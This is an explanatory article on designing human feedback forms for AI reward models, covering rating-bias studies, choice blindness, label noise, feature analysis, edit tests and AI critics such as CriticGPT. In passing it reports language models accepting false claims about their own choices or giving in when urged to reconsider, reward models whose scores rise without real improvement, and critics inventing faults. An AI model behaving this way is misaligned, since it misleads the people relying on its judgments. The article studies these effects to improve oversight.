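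Of the 21 women who gave no reasons, 20 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who gave reasons. On a nine-point scale, women who gave no reasons rated the paintings an average of 3.2 points higher than the humorous posters, while those who gave reasons rated them 0.6 points higher. When an experimenter phoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, even though both groups had rated the posters they went on to choose equally highly.

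The MIT Press Reader notes that the jam tasters' reasons matched their ratings closely, perhaps because they thought the experimenters would check for consistency. The poster study also weakens this objection, because the women knew they would not have to hand in their reasons. The experimenter threw the sheets away, and the women made their choices unobserved.

Memory may also have affected the results of the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before giving reasons for any of them. In an early version, five people gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too small a sample to show much. A chatbot's answer stays on the screen while the rater gives reasons, so memory should matter less.

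The poster study was about as small as the jam study and came from the same research group, so it is not an independent replication. The two studies show that explaining a preference can change it, but they are too small to show how often. In AI feedback, the objection about expert taste matters when raters judge something like tone, but hardly at all when they flag an invented citation.

### Rating the parts of a bad experience

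Much larger studies have tested a milder request, in which people rate an experience's attributes instead of explaining their opinion. Ten experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (volume 51, issue 4) each had at least 1,000 participants and were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, people imagined a restaurant visit and gave it one to five stars. Half also rated the food, service, ambiance and value. When something had gone wrong during the visit, people with the longer form gave overall ratings 0.30 stars higher. When everything had gone well, the difference was only 0.06 stars, which could easily be chance. The longer form therefore narrowed the gap between good and bad experiences by about a quarter of a star. An experiment with Airbnb stays had nearly identical results.

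The effect was smaller for real experiences. People who recalled an actual restaurant visit or car ride with something wrong gave it 2.69 stars on the short form and 2.85 on the long one. Others, who viewed an online gallery of three mediocre paintings and one bad one, gave the gallery 3.24 stars, or 3.43 if they also rated attributes such as originality.

Later experiments varied the extra questions. The table shows how each version changed overall ratings of bad experiences, compared with asking only for an overall rating.

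| Experiment | All attributes | Only the bad attributes | Only the good attributes | Text box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Airbnb (5 stars) | +0.18 | – | – | −0.25 |
| 6: Airbnb (5 stars) | +0.36 | +0.26 | – | – |
| 7: Airbnb (5 stars) | +0.24 | – | −0.06 | – |
| 8: Restaurants (5 stars) | +0.30 | +0.57 | +0.22 | – |
| 9: Flights, dentists, sneakers and bookcases (10 stars) | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.03 | – |

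Asking only about bad attributes raised ratings in all three experiments, while asking only about good attributes had a clear effect in just one. These results count against the idea that the longer form raises ratings by reminding people of what went well, because asking only about good attributes should then have raised them the most.

The researchers conclude that people dislike being negative twice. A guest who had bad service wants to be both truthful and kind, but with a single rating has to choose between the two. If the form also has a rating for service, the guest can give a low score there and a more generous one overall.

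There was no sign that writing a comment made people more generous in this way. People who also had to write a short review of a bad Airbnb stay gave it 0.25 stars less than people who gave only a rating, and 0.43 stars less than people who rated attributes. The 0.25 drop may not be real, because about 8% of people dropped out when they had to write something, compared with 2% of those who gave only a rating. The researchers suggest that people may think a comment is likely to be ignored, or that a complaint in words doesn't replace one in numbers.

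Free text may not be harmless, since the jam tasters also wrote freely and their ratings changed. They had to explain their opinion of each jam before rating it, whereas the Airbnb guests wrote a review alongside their rating and never had to give reasons for their feelings. A comment box below a verdict is closer to the Airbnb experiment, and a compulsory "explain your reasoning" box above it is closer to the jam study.

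The last experiment tested whether the overall rating was more accurate on a short form with only that rating or on a long form that also included attribute ratings. People imagined a bad restaurant visit, rated it out of ten, and then said how likely they were to go there or recommend it to a friend. Overall ratings averaged 3.43 on the long form and 2.70 on the short one, but people who filled out the long form were no more willing to go. The correlation between the overall rating and these intentions was 0.67 on the short form (45% of the variance) and 0.56 on the long one (31%).

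This is the most worrying result for a developer who trains a reward model on overall scores. Suppose a rater gives the ibuprofen answer one star for accuracy and, having already recorded the complaint there, gives it three stars overall instead of two. Training on only the overall score then penalizes the answer less for the invented trial than it would have with a simpler form. The developer could recover some of the lost penalty by also training on the accuracy score, since the attribute ratings contain information of their own.

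The effect may be smaller when people rate AI responses, because a paid rater has less reason to be kind to a chatbot than a guest has to be kind to a host. Most of the experiments also used imagined experiences. Three further studies by the same researchers found no significant effect, although one was probably too small and people in the other two mostly recalled good experiences.

### How often food researchers see a shift

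Food companies often ask consumers to score how much they like a product and to describe it in the same session, so sensory scientists have repeatedly checked whether describing the product changes the score.

*Investigation of bias of hedonic scores when co-eliciting product attribute information* (Jaeger, Giacalone and colleagues, 2013) reports nine studies of products including beer, fruit and crackers. Adding a check-all-that-apply (CATA) checklist caused only weak and temporary shifts in liking. *Lack of evidence that concurrent sensory product characterisation using CATA questions bias hedonic scores* (Jaeger and Ares, 2014) reports no shift in six more studies with over 700 consumers.

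Jaeger, Hunter and colleagues (2015) found no shift in liking scores from just-about-right questions, like the one about sweetness in the lemonade example, although these questions had a worse reputation. Their paper, *The concurrent use of JAR and CATA questions in hedonic scaling*, covers seven studies with 762 consumers and reports some evidence that people distinguished the products better when asked these questions. The forms also contained a checklist, so the result is most relevant to companies that already use one.

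Later results were less consistent. *Concurrent elicitation of hedonic and CATA/RATA responses with Chinese and Korean consumers* (Jaeger, Kim and colleagues, 2017) found no shift in liking in seven studies with checklists, but liking fell in one of four studies in which people also rated the attributes they ticked. In *Risk of hedonic bias in sensory co‐elicitations* (Jaeger, Jin and colleagues, 2020), describing the product changed liking in three of five studies. Changing only the words on the checklist changed liking in two of three studies.

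Across the papers from 2014 to 2020, 4 of 29 comparisons between forms with and without the extra questions found a shift in liking. The true share may be higher, because small studies can miss small effects. The average effect in the *Journal of Consumer Research* experiments was 0.27 standard deviations, or about 0.3 stars out of five. A simple comparison needs around 215 people on each form for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, but the seven studies with just-about-right questions averaged 109 people in total. Tasters score several samples each, which makes small effects easier to detect, but "no evidence of bias" in such a study does not rule out a shift of a quarter of a star.

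The direction of the shift is also hard to predict. Attribute questions raised consumers' ratings of bad restaurants, but liking fell in the 2017 and 2020 papers where they report a direction. The difference may depend on what the person has already noticed. A diner knows that the service was bad, and a box for service gives them somewhere to put the complaint, whereas a taster may not notice a slight bitterness until they see the word on a checklist. In the 2020 studies, liking fell when the words drew attention to particular characteristics of individual samples.

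The restaurant researchers use a similar argument to explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. Schneider and colleagues had people watch a video of stick figures killing one another. Viewers gave it a lower overall rating if the form asked about the story, presumably because they hadn't minded the lack of a story until then.

This could help a developer. If a form asks whether the cited sources exist, a lay rater may check the trial in the ibuprofen answer and correctly change an approving verdict to a flag. But that verdict doesn't show whether the rater would have noticed the fault without the prompt, and the developer can't compare it with verdicts from a form that lacks the question. The question may also make raters suspicious of sound citations, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

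### Which question comes first

Asking for the verdict first does not always protect it from the questions that follow, because raters see the same form many times and learn what is coming. In the 2020 studies, people scored their liking of each sample before they saw its checklist, and the choice of words on the checklist still affected their scores. In the consumer experiments, the overall rating came at the top of the form. In a supplementary study, people gave more generous ratings even when they had only been told that attribute ratings would follow on the next page.

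The verdict can also influence the reasons. *‘Liking then CATA’ or ‘CATA then liking’?* describes four wine tastings, each with 66 to 103 people, who were randomly assigned to complete a checklist of the wine's attributes either before or after scoring how much they liked it. The order did not affect how much people liked the wines on average, but the checklist was more informative when it came first. In the first tasting, it took about 15 people to show that the wines differed in their attributes if the checklist came first, and 21 if the liking score did. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who have just scored a wine tick attributes that justify the score.

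The checklist-first groups also showed more differences in liking between wines. This is some evidence against always putting the verdict first, but it is not strong, because the groups were small and many of the same students took part in three of the tastings. Tasters also considered only nine attributes, most of which they could perceive directly. A list of words is less helpful to a rater who cannot see what is wrong with a citation.

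Asking people how much they like a product can also change their other answers. *Examination of effects on situational appropriateness when co‐elicited with hedonic product responses* reports nine studies that asked people which occasions a product would suit. Adding a liking question significantly changed the answers in eight of them. So if a developer needs both the diagnosis and the verdict to be unprompted, it is safest to get them from different people.

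### Choices for an AI feedback form

None of these experiments had people judge AI outputs, so the following recommendations are inferences from jam, wine, posters and restaurants.

The most cautious option is to have one group of raters give verdicts and another give reasons. Hosking and colleagues did something similar in their study of confident wording, where one group marked errors and another scored quality. However, the second group may notice different faults, so their comments cannot explain a particular verdict from the first group.

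If the developer needs a verdict and a reason from the same person, the form should collect the verdict first, on its own page, and lock it before asking for the reason. Locking stops raters from withdrawing a flag that turns out to be hard to explain. Raters can still anticipate the question, so the developer should ask for reasons on a random subset of items, without warning raters which ones.

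Whether the form asks for reasons should not depend on the verdict. If a comment box appears only after a flag, raters will soon learn that approving an answer saves them work. But if the form asked for reasons on a random 10% of items, the example rater from earlier, who flags 135 of 1,000 answers, would explain only about 14 flags. About 4 of those would concern a genuine fault. A developer who needs more explanations could show the flagged answers, mixed with unflagged ones, to a second group.

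The choice between free text and a checklist depends on which risk matters more. Free text does not suggest faults to the rater, and in the Airbnb experiment it did not make people more generous. But it takes longer, drives some people away and leaves the developer with comments to sort. A checklist is quicker to analyse, but it can suggest some faults and leave others out. *Check-all-that-apply questions* describes three studies with 335 consumers in which an attribute's position on the checklist affected how often people ticked it, and changed conclusions about how the products differed. Varying the order between raters would spread this bias more evenly across the list.

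Ratings for individual attributes look like the riskiest format if the developer mainly wants an overall verdict, but they may still be the right choice if the developer wants accurate scores for the attributes themselves. Gal and Rucker found that diners who had bad service but could rate only the food gave the food a lower score. If a form asks only about helpfulness, raters may likewise lower that score because they dislike the tone.

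A developer comparing two models should use the same rating form for both. If raters judged last month's model on a short form and this month's on a form with attribute ratings, a rise of 0.3 stars could come entirely from the change in form.

### A split test

A developer can find out whether asking for a reason changes verdicts by comparing feedback forms on answers that specialists have already checked. The developer should randomly assign each rater to a single form, because raters who switch between forms will carry their expectations from one to the other. One group gives only verdicts. Another gives a verdict, which the form locks, and then a reason. A third gives the reason before the verdict. All three groups judge the same mixture of faulty and sound answers.

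The developer then compares hit and false-alarm rates and uses them to calculate d′ (how well raters distinguish faulty answers from sound ones) and c (how reluctant they are to flag). These invented results show why both measures are necessary.

| Form | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Verdict, then reason | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
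| Reason, then verdict | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | 0.26 |

The hit rate is 10 points lower on both forms that ask for a reason, but the causes differ. Raters who give the reason afterwards still tell the answers apart as well as before, but they are more reluctant to flag, perhaps because they expect to have to defend the flag. The developer might correct this by telling them that a vague reason, or none, is acceptable. Raters who give the reason first are worse at telling the answers apart, so encouraging them to flag more would only add false alarms.

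The experiment needs about 290 independent judgments of faulty answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in hit rate from 80% to 70%. Judgments by the same rater are not fully independent, because some raters flag more readily than others. If each rater judges m faulty answers and the correlation between one rater's judgments is ρ, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 faulty answers per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 570 judgments, or 29 raters. The answers should contain many different faults, as they should when testing individual raters.

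Detecting a smaller drop, from 80% to 75%, requires about 1,100 independent judgments per group, nearly four times as many. A drop large enough to matter can still produce a result that isn't statistically significant, so the developer should decide beforehand how large a drop would be acceptable, then check whether the margin of error rules out a larger one.

If the developer trains on pairwise choices, the test can use pairs in which specialists have established that one answer is better, and measure how often each group picks that answer. A reason question would do no harm here if it made raters equally generous to both answers, but if it made them more generous only to the worse one, it would narrow the gap between the two and produce more wrong choices.

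Finally, the developer should record how many raters in each group quit or skip items. If people who dislike writing leave the groups that have to give reasons, the remaining raters may be more patient than those in the verdict-only group, and their extra care could hide the damage that asking for reasons does to the verdicts. The test should also run long enough for raters to get used to the form, since someone on their third answer may not yet expect to be asked for reasons.

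## Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Even if a form collects reasons without disturbing the verdicts, the developer still doesn't know whether those are the real reasons. Comparing a rater's reason with a specialist's assessment can show whether the answer has the fault the rater named, but not whether that fault led to the verdict. A rater may flag an answer for something else and then say, correctly, that it is too long.

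### Comparing users with specialists

Usability researchers have tried to rely less on specialists by having users diagnose their own difficulties. In *An Exploration of End-User Critical Incident Classification* (Capra, 2001), users reported critical incidents from a recording of a test session and classified each one with the User Action Framework, a decision tree of usability problems. Classifying an incident can take up to six decisions, according to MeasuringU's *Frameworks for Classifying UI Problems*. Capra concluded that users were not good at diagnosing their own incidents because proper classification required so much detail, but they seemed to supply information that an expert observer would have missed.

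The framework may be partly to blame. When ten usability experts used it to classify 15 problems, they too agreed least at the lowest levels of the tree. Users' descriptions could also mislead. In *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, Capra (2006) recalls an earlier study in which 24 users often reported working out how to do something without mentioning the problem that had delayed them. Some descriptions used the wrong term, such as "pull-down menu" for a list that accepts several selections. Capra compares the specialist's job to that of a doctor who has to infer a disease from the patient's account of the symptoms.

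Specialists often disagree with one another, which makes them a weaker standard. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 problems they found in total, only 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by just one. Hertzum and Jacobsen later reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* and found the same pattern among novice and experienced evaluators, and for cosmetic and severe problems. According to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, they put the agreement between evaluators at 5% to 65%. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) had nine experienced professionals analyse the same moderated sessions. On average, each reported a third of the problems that the group reported.

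In Capra's larger 2006 study, 44 evaluators (21 practitioners and 23 graduate students) watched the same ten-minute recording of four people using the Internet Movie Database to find films in which two actors had both appeared. The average evaluator found 22% of the 41 problems and 34% of the 18 severe ones. Two evaluators typically found about nine problems each and had about five in common. The practitioners, whose median experience was ten years, found no more problems than the students.

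Capra also used simulations to explain why smaller studies tend to report better results. Researchers usually compile the full list of problems from whatever their evaluators find, so fewer evaluators produce a shorter list, and each appears to have found more of it. With only two evaluators, the average share of problems each one found in Capra's data would have been 68% instead of 22%. A developer who has two specialists draw up the list of faults in a set of chatbot answers could likewise overestimate how many of the faults each specialist catches.

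Even people with training can detect a problem without diagnosing its cause. Evaluators who found more problems did not write better descriptions of them. Two students found the same number of problems, but one wrote nine descriptions of about 90 words each, and the other wrote 50 that averaged 17 words. Both noticed that people had trouble with a search that required them to tick two names. The first student explained that people who started from one actor's page expected to tick only the other actor. The second wrote that the user "did not check two names", so a developer reading the description wouldn't learn why.

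A rater whose reason differs from one specialist's diagnosis isn't necessarily wrong, because the specialist may have missed something or the answer may have two faults. A second specialist helps, since adding a second evaluator raised the number of problems found by 30–43% in Capra's simulations. But specialists can only establish what is wrong with an answer, so researchers have to test the raters to find out whether they know what they reacted to.

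### Raters who defended the wrong answer

Wu used a method from psychology to test whether stated reasons are the real ones. In the original experiment, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

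Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to choose the better response in 20 pairs of short chatbot responses. After half of the choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, said it was the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

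One pair of responses explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose the response that described the link to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Wu compared each justification with both responses in the pair and found that most were less damning.

| What the justification contained | Number of swaps | Share |
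|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the response the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the wrong response. Over a third described the response that the person had originally chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. For example, one participant praised the extra detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which only the original choice contained. Excluding objections and vague praise, 62% of the justifications (69 of 111) fit the original choice. These people remembered something about the response they had picked, but that doesn't prove they picked it for that reason.

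The exact split is uncertain because language models sorted the justifications. Wu had the first round checked by hand, but in the second round only the justifications that seemed to defend the wrong response were reviewed, and 13 of them were reclassified. A similar review of the other groups might have moved some justifications into that group.

The study also weakens confidence in verdicts. People with a firm preference for one response should object when a form shows the other as their choice, especially when the page appears less than a second later. Few did, which suggests that many of the preferences were slight. Participants also agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. The swap can also do harm, because in earlier experiments cited by Wu, false feedback about people's choices influenced what they chose later. A feedback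 form that displays the wrong answer by mistake could therefore affect a rater's next verdicts.

However, the design made the swaps hard to spot. The justification page showed only one response, without its A or B label, so participants had to recognise it from memory. Some pairs may also have been hard to tell apart, since Wu excluded only those with nearly identical wording. Professional platforms often keep both responses on screen, and Wu accepts that raters using them might notice more swaps.

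Some participants also seem to have noticed the swaps and said nothing. Wu counts 40% of participants as showing some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who hadn't objected to any of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. A paid worker may reasonably assume that the website has a bug and carry on.

Wu argues that this silence makes no difference to training, because annotation platforms record only the label. But the participants had already made their choices when the swap happened, and an ordinary platform would have stored those choices correctly, so the result does not show that 91% of labels are wrong. Repeating some pairs, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, would test the verdicts more directly.

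Replacing the raters with language models doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu had fifteen models choose a response and explain why, then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. All fifteen could look back at their explanations. When Wu had them give only a label at first, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though only four of the fifteen models became significantly worse. When Wu stated their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, most models gave in, at a median rate of 91%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

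### How wrong choices affect a reward model

If many verdicts are unstable, we need to know how much this harms training. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. For a model with 86 million parameters, this gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For one with 2 billion, it halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

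A halved signal is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose two answers should have a score gap of 1, so that raters prefer A 73% of the time. If 30% of the labels are then reversed at random, A appears to win

0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.59

of the comparisons. By the formula for σ, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.37. The gap has shrunk by well over half, but A still scores higher, and with enough data the reward model would still rank the two correctly. Wu sees the steady accuracy as a sign that the usual measure misses the damage. It is also roughly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for random errors.

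With limited data, a smaller gap still causes mistakes. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, the smaller model ranked about 20% of the test pairs differently from a version trained on the original labels. Its scores also correlated more strongly with length (0.29, up from 0.16). When labels contain less useful information, a reward model may rely more on features that are easy to measure.

Errors on close calls did more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the ranking changed for about 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% for reversing the pairs with the largest gaps. Wu argues that choice blindness is most common on close calls, which would make it more damaging than random error. But the evidence for this comes from the language models, because the human experiment did not measure how strongly people preferred a response.

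Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, as expected, since such labels contain no information. But the reward model's scores for its picks still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the selection was working.

### Looking for reasons in the choices

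Another way to check a stated reason is to see whether it fits a pattern in many people's choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that finds such patterns without asking raters anything. It resembles preference mapping in food research, except that no panel has to decide beforehand which features to score.

The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then learns to describe each difference using an average of four features from a set of 32. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't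 match the feature's actual values.

Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the responses, and α is a constant. A large positive β means that people tend to choose responses with more of the feature, even after allowing for length. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19.

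To see whether the features were meaningful, Movva and colleagues compared them with explanations annotators had written for some of the choices in one dataset. A language model judged whether each of 5,000 explanations matched any feature active for the pair of responses it explained, and found a match for 60.4%. With four randomly chosen inactive features instead, it still found a match for 33.3%, presumably because a comment such as "more helpful" fits many descriptions.

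The 27-point difference is good evidence that stated reasons contain real information, but they also seem to miss a lot or to be too vague to check. If a third of explanations would match by chance, a simple correction puts the share that matched for some other reason at (60.4 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), or about 41%. The true share could be higher, since 32 features can't cover everything people notice.

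But a match does not prove that the reason caused the choice. An active feature is a difference between two responses, and people can describe a real difference without having cared about it when they chose. In Wu's experiment, one participant defended a rejected response by praising its clear list of steps. Only the rejected response had such a list, so this explanation could have counted as a match.

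The link between features and choices is also only a correlation, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. In the same dataset as the written explanations, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 points. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the user's question, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

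A correlation can still be useful, because a reward model may learn it whether or not it is the cause of people's votes. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users often voted against responses that correctly refused harmful requests. They reversed the labels of 1,000 comparisons in which this pattern was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They did not need to know why people voted that way, but a developer who wants to repair an answer does need to know what people objected to.

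### Running an edit test

An edit test, which changes only the feature that a reason names, can show whether that reason is the real one. Suppose raters flagged a group of medical answers, mostly for being too long, but specialists found an invented citation in each.

1. Make an edited version of each answer for each possible cause. The shortened version should keep the citation and all the main claims. The version without the citation should stay about the same length, or a drop in flags could be due to the missing sentence.

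2. Keep an unedited version as a control.

3. Randomly assign new raters to the versions, so that nobody sees the same answer twice. Ask them only whether the answer has a fault.

4. Subtract the share of flags for each edited version from the share for the control.

Here are some invented results.

| Version | Raters who flag it | Drop from control |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70% | – |
| Shortened | 65% | 5 points |
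| Citation removed | 25% | 45 points |

The raters' most common reason for flagging was length, but length explains only 5 percentage points of the flag rate. The faulty citation explains 45, so the raters were mostly wrong about the reason, although their flags depended heavily on a real fault.

The control matters because the developer chose answers that had already been flagged once. Some of those flags came from unusually strict raters or were careless mistakes, so new raters flag only 70% of the unchanged answers. Without the control, the developer might compare 65% with the original 100% and conclude that length explained the 35-point drop.

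The effect of length may not be real. With 200 independent judgments of each version, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the effect of shortening the answers could be anywhere from 14 points fewer flags to 4 points more. A developer would need nearly 1,400 judgments per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point effect. The citation's effect is much clearer, at 36 to 54 points. A developer can often stop before measuring a small effect precisely, since a reason that explains very little may not be worth fixing.

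The developer can also test both edits together. If their effects add up, raters should flag 20% of the answers that are shorter and have no citation. A different result would mean the edits interact. For instance, raters might be more likely to notice a suspicious citation in a short answer, so testing shortening alone could understate the benefit of brevity.

Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. A chatbot that shortens an answer may also improve its style, and the developer would then mistake the effect of better writing for the effect of length. To guard against this, the developer can have the same chatbot rewrite the control without shortening it. Removing an invented citation takes out a falsehood, but it also makes the answer less academic. Where a real source exists, the developer could substitute it for the invented one. If flags fall as much as they did when the citation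 was removed, raters were probably responding to something about the false citation; otherwise, they may simply dislike citations.

As in preference mapping, averages can hide disagreement. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators in one dataset preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most people preferred lists. Repeating the test with people who have often complained about length helps, because length may be their real reason even if it isn't for most raters.

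An edit test shows what raters react to, which may not be the worst fault. If removing the invented citation didn't change how often raters flagged the answer, that would mean they hadn't noticed the citation, and the answer would be just as dangerous. An edit can also reduce flags without improving the answer. Without its invented trial, the ibuprofen answer still claims that the drug is safe to take with blood-pressure medicine, but raters might flag it less often because the suspicious detail is gone. A specialist should therefore check the edited answer before anyone treats it as fixed.

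### Testing a reward model's reasons

Developers can run the same kind of test on a reward model, which can't explain its scores. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to propose reasons why a reward model scored one response above another. To test each reason, a rewriter added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the reason is correct, the first edit should raise the response's score and the second should lower it.

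GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, proposed plausible reasons, but they passed both tests only 35–38% of the time across three reward models. He and colleagues then trained their own explainers to favour reasons that had passed the tests. Even these explainers' reasons passed both tests only 38–48% of the time.

This version of the test costs less because a reward model can score thousands of edited answers without the fatigue or memory of earlier versions that affects human raters. It also normally gives the same text the same score each time, so the developer doesn't need new raters to measure how much verdicts vary. The rewriter can still make unintended changes, and the results show only what affects the reward model's scores.

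Showing the same edited answers to raters and the reward model would reveal whether they respond to the same things. If removing the invented citation cuts raters' flags by 45 points but barely changes the reward model's score, the model has not learned what the raters were objecting to. If shortening the answer changes the score a lot but hardly affects the flags, the model probably gives length more weight than the raters do.

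## Giving the diagnosis to specialists and AI critics

Edit tests are too slow to run on every flag. A developer who needs a cause for each one can ask the rater only for the flag and have someone else look for the cause. In the ibuprofen case, the hand-over would go like this:

1. The rater flags the answer, and the form stores the flag before anyone suggests a cause.
2. A specialist or an AI critic lists possible causes and quotes the passage each one concerns. The list might include the answer's length, a missing warning about blood pressure, and a trial that does not exist.
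3. Someone checks each suggestion against the answer and outside sources.

The person doing the checking could be another nonexpert, provided that nonexperts can recognise a correct diagnosis they could not have produced.

### Recognising a correct diagnosis

Some diagnoses are easy to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested models at OpenAI on several tasks, including logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "g is false, or f is true, or a is true", and the solver must make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. One proposed solution broke this clause by making g true and f and a false. Finding the broken clause may require going through the whole list, but anyone told which clause it is can confirm the fault by checking three letters.

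Critiques of ordinary writing are harder to judge. When labelers compared critiques of summaries, they agreed about 75% of the time, no better than when they compared the summaries themselves. People can also prefer a critique because it sounds right. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) examined which qualities predicted people's choices between chatbots' worked answers, mostly to maths and logic questions. Plausibility, defined as sounding right regardless of truth, was among the best predictors, along with correctness and completeness. Language models scored most of the answers for these qualities, so this is only indirect evidence of why people chose as they did.

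### Critiques of summaries

In the main experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labelers saw a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and wrote as many criticisms of the summary as they could. Some also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could use, edit or ignore. In one set, each summary contained a flaw that its writer had deliberately hidden. The summary's writer later checked whether the labelers had found the flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

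| Misleading summaries | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques clearly helped, although labelers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Labelers wrote more criticisms, and the share that were valid hardly changed, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Someone would have to filter these out. Labelers edited only 15% of the model critiques they used, and most of the additional criticisms concerned minor faults.

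Saunders and colleagues also compared detection and diagnosis in models. A model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers took the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious the valid criticism was, and the researchers took the answer with the less serious criticism. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect flaws that it does not explain.

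The first way did better on summaries and logic puzzles, and the second did better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. This gap may not mean that the models had spotted faults they could not describe. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a careless labeler's writing style and mark the answer down without finding a fault in it. They also accept that critiques cannot reveal a problem that a model cannot put into words.

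### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with them. They tested it on inserted bugs and natural ones. To create the inserted bugs, contractors added subtle errors to code that ChatGPT had written, recorded each change, and tried to ensure that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which contractors had already caught and described. These were less severe and easier to find than the inserted ones, and they exclude any mistake that the original contractor overlooked.

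For comparison, contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT wrote their own reviews. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code. Even so, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs. In blind comparisons on natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's review to a human's 63% of the time. They preferred reviews by people working with CriticGPT to those by people working alone 60% of the time.

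CriticGPT invented faults less often than ChatGPT but much more often than the human reviewers, and it also made more trivial complaints. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer faults. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so much of their contribution was rejecting bad diagnoses. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also contained more false claims, so a developer can't safely improve a critic just by asking it for more faults.

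When the contractors judged critiques in these tests, they could see a description of the known bug. They agreed well on whether a critique mentioned that bug, but much less on which of two critiques was better when they had no such description. Raters usually don't have one, which makes a correct diagnosis much harder to recognise.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that badly.

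The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped people see flaws. The 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had picked out, and a convincing but false critique may have lowered some ratings. The contractor found nothing that serious in the other 76%. But a developer with thousands of supposedly flawless answers would benefit from a tool that narrows the search this much.

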